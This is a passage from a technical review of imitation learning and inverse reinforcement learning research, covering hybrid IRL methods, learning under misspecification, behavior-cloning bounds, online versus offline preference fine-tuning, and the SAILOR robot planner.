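Their advice doesn't cover HyIRL, and neither paper compares HyIRL with HyPE directly. The closest comparison favors pessimism. On MuJoCo, HyPE is SAC trained on expert and learner data, which is nearly the same as the baseline that HyIRL with CQL beat on all four tasks. This is only suggestive, because the rewards, noise and tuning differed. For the maze, Ren and colleagues built their methods on TD3+BC, an offline RL algorithm that adds a cloning term to keep the policy near the data. The two papers are therefore closer in practice than their arguments about pessimism suggest.

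According to the contribution statement in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren implemented the algorithms and ran all the experiments. Swamy proposed the project, derived the reduction to expert-competitive policy search, devised the algorithms, proved the theorems and wrote most of the text. Choudhury came up with the proof that LAMPS meets the oracle condition and wrote the advice on choosing a method. Bagnell, Steven Wu and Choudhury advised. Bagnell's influence is easier to see in the components, since Bagnell co-wrote the papers behind PSDP, NRPI, HyQ and LAMPS. Bagnell and Wu also co-chaired the committee for Swamy's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Interactive Learning* (2026), in which Swamy wrote, "No one has shaped the way I think about problems more than Drew."

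## When the learner cannot copy the expert, and when copying is enough (2024 to 2026)

The guarantees for FILTER, HyPE and HyPER assume realizability, and many real learners violate it. A self-driving car senses the road differently from the human driver it learns from, and a humanoid robot has different joints from the person it copies. Even two robots of the same model differ after slight wear. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Nicolas Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury, Wen Sun and Swamy examined whether expert resets still work when the learner's policy class doesn't contain the expert's policy. Bagnell is not an author but is thanked in the acknowledgments for discussions.

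### Efficient search without realizability

Without further assumptions, no efficient method exists. The proof uses a lower bound for ordinary reinforcement learning from Zeyu Jia and colleagues. For any horizon H and any number C up to 2^H, there are a set of C policies and a family of problems, with two actions per step, in which getting within 1/4 of optimal takes on the order of C queries. This holds even if the learner can query a simulator that starts anywhere, or an expert who reveals the exact value of any action. At H = 20, C can be about a million. FILTER's bound contains only the logarithm of the number of policies, a logarithm of about 14 in this case, so its guarantee depended heavily on realizability.

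Interaction and computation are the scarce resources, not demonstrations. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also describe a tournament algorithm, STILE, which needs a number of demonstrations that grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, even under misspecification. But STILE compares every pair of policies. A million policies make about 500 billion pairs, and a neural network can represent far more than a million policies.

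Efficient learning therefore needs some other assumption, and the one they propose is reward-agnostic policy completeness. Roughly, whenever the learner could do better in the expert's states, its policy class must contain a policy that captures most of the improvement. That policy doesn't have to take the expert's actions. For a policy π and a reward function r, the advantage A(s, a) is the extra reward from taking action a once in state s and then following π, compared with following π throughout. The policy completeness error is

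ε_Π = max over π and r of { E[max over a of A(s, a)] − max over π′ of E[A(s, π′(s))] }.

Both averages are over the expert's states s, and π and π′ are policies in the learner's class. The first average is the gain from choosing the best action separately in every state. The second is the largest gain that any single policy in the class can achieve.

Suppose the expert reaches two junctions equally often, and they look identical in the learner's camera images. The correct turn is left at one and right at the other, and a correct turn earns 1 more than a wrong one. Choosing separately at each junction earns 0.5 more on average than any rule that treats them alike, so ε_Π is at least 0.5. If a wrong turn instead reduces the reward by 1 on every remaining step, the error can approach H/2.

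With |R| candidate reward functions, scaled between 0 and 1, and N rounds of the outer loop, the average learned policy falls short of the expert by at most

Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(ln|R|/N).

More interaction reduces ε, the error of the policy search (PSDP), and more rounds reduce the last term, the reward player's regret. Training cannot reduce the first term, because ε_Π depends only on the environment, the policy class and the candidate rewards. If ε_Π stays constant as H grows, the loss from misspecification grows only linearly with H. In the worst case, ε_Π equals H and the loss is again quadratic.

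A loss that grows only linearly with H can still be large. At H = 100, an ε_Π of 0.5 allows a shortfall of 50, half of the largest possible gap. The paper suggests setting ε to 1/H to make the second term linear, but at H = 100 that term then equals 100, the largest possible gap.

Realizability also does not imply policy completeness. A class that contains only the expert's policy is realizable, but its ε_Π is positive if any candidate reward leaves the expert room to improve. And because ε_Π is a worst case over every policy and every reward, there is no obvious way to measure it for a neural network. The theorem shows that efficient imitation is possible under misspecification, but it would be hard to check in advance whether it applies to a particular robot.

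### Choosing where to restart

If the learner can't follow the expert's path, the expert's states may be the wrong states to start training from. GUITAR (Guiding Imitaters with Arbitrary Roll-ins), the algorithm behind the bound above, can restart the learner from any chosen set of states, including those recorded from worse drivers or clumsy teleoperation. GUITAR uses such recordings only for restarts, because if they were also used as examples of good behavior, the reward player would learn to reward clumsiness.

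The theory promises a benefit from extra recordings only under rather narrow conditions. Let n be the number of expert samples, m the number of extra samples, and c the logarithm of |Π||R|/δ. Let C_B be the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the expert visits a state to how often the other policy does. The condition for a benefit simplifies to

C_B < (1 + √(c/n)) / (1 + √(c/(n + m))).

If n equals c and m is very large, the right-hand side is close to 2, so the other policy must visit each of the expert's states at least about half as often as the expert does. With a hundred times more expert samples, the right-hand side falls to 1.1. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so extra recordings may still help in practice when it fails.

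In the experiments, the choice of restart states often decided whether the learner succeeded at all:

- On AntMaze-Large, restarts from only the short demonstrations did about as well as restarts from all of them, while restarts from only the long ones failed. The short demonstrations cluster nearer the goals.
- In a U-shaped maze, an obstacle blocked the expert's route for the learner, which had to find another way. GUITAR restarted from the states of a different policy that could reach the goal, and it was the only interactive method to solve the task.
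- In another version, a safety rule kept the learner out of the bottom half of the maze. Restarting only from the expert states in the first hallway sped up learning.
- On the Humanoid and Walker robots, the learner had different joint ranges or limb sizes from the expert, so FILTER could not run at all. Restarts from a good policy for the learner's own body sped up learning.

The last result is harder to apply than the AntMaze-Large result, because it requires a good policy for the new body before training starts. The AntMaze-Large result needs only the demonstrations. Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025), in *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, found something similar in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known. (Bagnell is not an author.) Their method restarts more often from demonstration states where the learner's episodes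 end early, which they assume are dangerous. In a simulated maze with a narrow bridge over lava, it learned faster than methods with 15 times as much expert data. Although they tested this in only one maze, both studies suggest that restarting evenly across the expert's states, as FILTER does, is not the best choice.

### When cloning is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behavioral cloning can often avoid its H² loss, the main reason for interacting with the environment. Bagnell is not an author, but the paper revisits an analysis he and Stéphane Ross published in 2010.

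They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy for giving low probability to the expert's action. Language models train on the same loss. Suppose the expert is deterministic and its policy is in the class. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy cloned from n demonstrations falls short of the expert by at most

8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where R is the largest total reward in an episode. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals H. Doubling the horizon then doubles the number of demonstrations needed, where the older analysis would have quadrupled it.

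The cliff problem doesn't contradict this. The older analysis gets its loss of 10 by multiplying the faulty learner's average error per step by H². Foster and colleagues multiply the chance that the learner leaves the expert's path at any point in the episode, 0.1, by H, which also gives 10. The two analyses differ in how many demonstrations it takes to reduce the error. In the older one, n demonstrations reduce the error *per step* to about log|Π|/n. Foster and colleagues prove that n demonstrations reduce the chance of any disagreement in a *whole episode* to about the same level, which removes a factor of H. Their proof relies on the fact that learner and expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control.

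The result requires that the number of candidate policies not grow quickly with H, which is reasonable when one network acts at every time step. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows with H and the quadratic loss returns. It also returns, in the worst case, if the expert acts at random. Cloning, too, depends on realizability, because if even the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε per step, cloning can lose on the order of RHε, which is εH² when R = H.

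Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walker and an Atari game, with rewards rescaled so that the expert always earned about 1. The learner had the same network architecture as the expert, which guaranteed that it could represent the expert's policy. The loss did not grow with the horizon on these tasks, but it did on a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences call for a more complex expert.

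They also prove that no imitation method can beat a loss of order H/n on every problem, even if it knows the environment's dynamics. This limit applies to IRL too, although they note that IRL scales better with the horizon than cloning in some other settings. But the theory hardly constrains the experiments of 2024, which typically used 64 demonstrations. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on loss at n = 64 is more than twice the total reward, so it doesn't rule out any outcome, including HyPE's lead over cloning.

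### Asking the expert

Foster returned to the question with Viano, Moulin and colleagues in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), which Bagnell did not co-author. "Interaction" here means asking the expert what it would do in states the learner has reached, as in DAgger, a 2011 method that Bagnell co-authored. IRL never asks the expert anything after the demonstrations, so the paper is not a direct defense of it. The paper does clarify what a learner needs to be able to represent.

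An expert may choose arbitrarily between two equally good actions in every state. A policy that copies the expert has to memorize these choices, but the expert's Q function gives both actions the same value. Viano and colleagues therefore assume only that the learner can represent the expert's Q function. Their algorithm, OVI, works forward from the first time step. At each step, it runs the policy learned so far and queries the expert for actions in the states it reaches. It then uses a game in which one player looks for the Q function that most favors the expert's actions and the other adjusts the policy in response.

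OVI needs a polynomial number of expert queries, but the bound grows as H⁹ when rewards are up to 1 per step. No human expert could answer that many on a long task, though ten rounds of labeling were enough in the experiments. These used four small control tasks, with an expert network of 64 neurons per layer and learner networks of between 2 and 64. Cloning and DAgger did well at 64 neurons per layer but got worse as the learner's network shrank, while OVI still did well with only two.

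Demonstrations alone cannot achieve this. A learner that never queries the expert may need a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states, even with two candidate Q functions and two-step episodes.

In the result most relevant to IRL, Viano and colleagues prove that even when the true reward is the only candidate and episodes last two steps, the number of rounds of interaction needed can grow in proportion to the number of states. The reward identifies the good states but not the actions that lead to them. Efficient learning therefore requires more than IRL's usual assumption that the true reward is among the candidates. It also requires an assumption about the policy, the values or the dynamics, such as the realizability assumption in the 2023 work.

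### Why a reward model helps language models

In language generation the dynamics are known, because each action adds a word or part of a word to the text. A learner also can't steer back after a mistake, because it can't delete what it has written. So two common reasons for interaction don't apply, yet reinforcement learning still improves language models. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, with Bagnell as last author, tried to explain why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025).

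They study fine-tuning on human preferences, where people have compared pairs of answers. Offline methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) adjust the policy directly to make the preferred answers more likely. Online methods first train a reward model on the same comparisons, then have the policy generate new answers and learn from the reward model's scores. Online training looks wasteful because it adds no new human judgments.

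Under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning on it is wasteful. A policy π defines a reward for any answer: the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the answer's words. If the reward class contains exactly the rewards defined this way, the best-fitting reward model corresponds to the best-fitting policy. Reinforcement learning on that reward, with a bonus for randomness, then recovers the policy that the offline method would have found directly.

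Experiments contradicted this equivalence. The task was to summarize forum posts with Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Both methods started from the same model and used DPO as the optimizer. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. Judged by GPT-4o, online training won by 10 to 12 percentage points across the amounts of preference data tested.

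Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the advantage of online over offline training. It doesn't seem to come simply from extra samples making optimization easier, because nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference. Nor does it seem to depend on reward models gaining more from varied data, since a round of online training still improved on the offline result when all the training summaries came from one policy.

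They favor the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. In a maze, a few successful routes may be enough to learn that reaching the goal without hitting a wall is good, whereas a policy has to know which way to turn in every cell. Training tends to find a simple reward model first, and reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while an offline method has to search all policies. The idea goes back to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 argument for IRL over cloning.

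The main experiment made writing hardly harder than judging by limiting summaries to two words, and online training then improved the win rate by only about 1 point. A second test rewarded word overlap with a human-written reference summary. Judging then requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Online training brought no gain in this test.

Both results fit the prediction, but they don't measure how complex the rewards and policies are. With two-word summaries, any method may also have little room to improve. The overlap test is stronger on this point, because another pass of offline training still raised the score slightly. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage to vanish with unlimited data, since enough comparisons would determine the right policy everywhere. This is compatible with the cloning theorem, in which the number of demonstrations needed depends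 on log|Π|. Learning a simple reward first would in effect make Π smaller.

### SAILOR

Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, applied these ideas to robot arms that work from camera images. Ren, Choudhury and Swamy are among the authors, but Bagnell is not. SAILOR starts from a diffusion policy, a popular kind of cloned policy that generates several actions at once, and adds a search that corrects its mistakes while the robot is acting:

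1. The diffusion policy proposes a plan for the next eight steps.
2. The planner samples 256 small corrections to the plan and predicts the outcome of each in a learned model of the environment. As in HyPER, the model trains on hybrid data.
3. A learned reward scores how expert-like the predicted states are, and a value estimate covers what happens after the eighth step.
4. The planner repeats the sampling around the best corrections. The robot then takes the first action of the corrected plan and starts again.

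During training, SAILOR also periodically teaches the diffusion policy to imitate the corrected plans.

The tests covered 12 simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a door, stacking blocks and using a tool. SAILOR succeeded more often than a diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations, on every task and at every data size tested. The diffusion policy stopped improving after about 100 demonstrations, and it still did worse with 200, roughly ten times as many as SAILOR had. A conventional IRL method that updated the diffusion policy directly also did worse than SAILOR, even with five times as much interaction.

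The comparison with diffusion policies holds demonstrations equal, but SAILOR also trains in the environment and does far more computation per action. The comparison is still informative about cloning. If Foster and colleagues' conditions hold, cloning's loss should keep falling with more demonstrations. A plateau suggests that some condition failed, perhaps because people don't act deterministically or because the cameras miss something the operator saw, though optimization problems could also cause one.

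A planner that searches extensively for actions with high learned reward might also exploit errors in that reward. Jain and colleagues sampled eight times as many corrections as in training, and performance did not drop. The reward also detected subtle failures, such as a robot grasping a tool correctly and then narrowly missing the hook.

The main experiments on FILTER, HyIRL, HyPE, HyPER, GUITAR and SAILOR all ran in simulators, and none tested the learned reward in a new environment or on a physical robot. SAILOR's reward would be hard to transfer to a different robot because it scores the internal states of one learned model rather than anything that robot could observe directly. The 2023 paper listed reusing a reward across problems among the benefits of IRL, but this line of work has not yet tested it.
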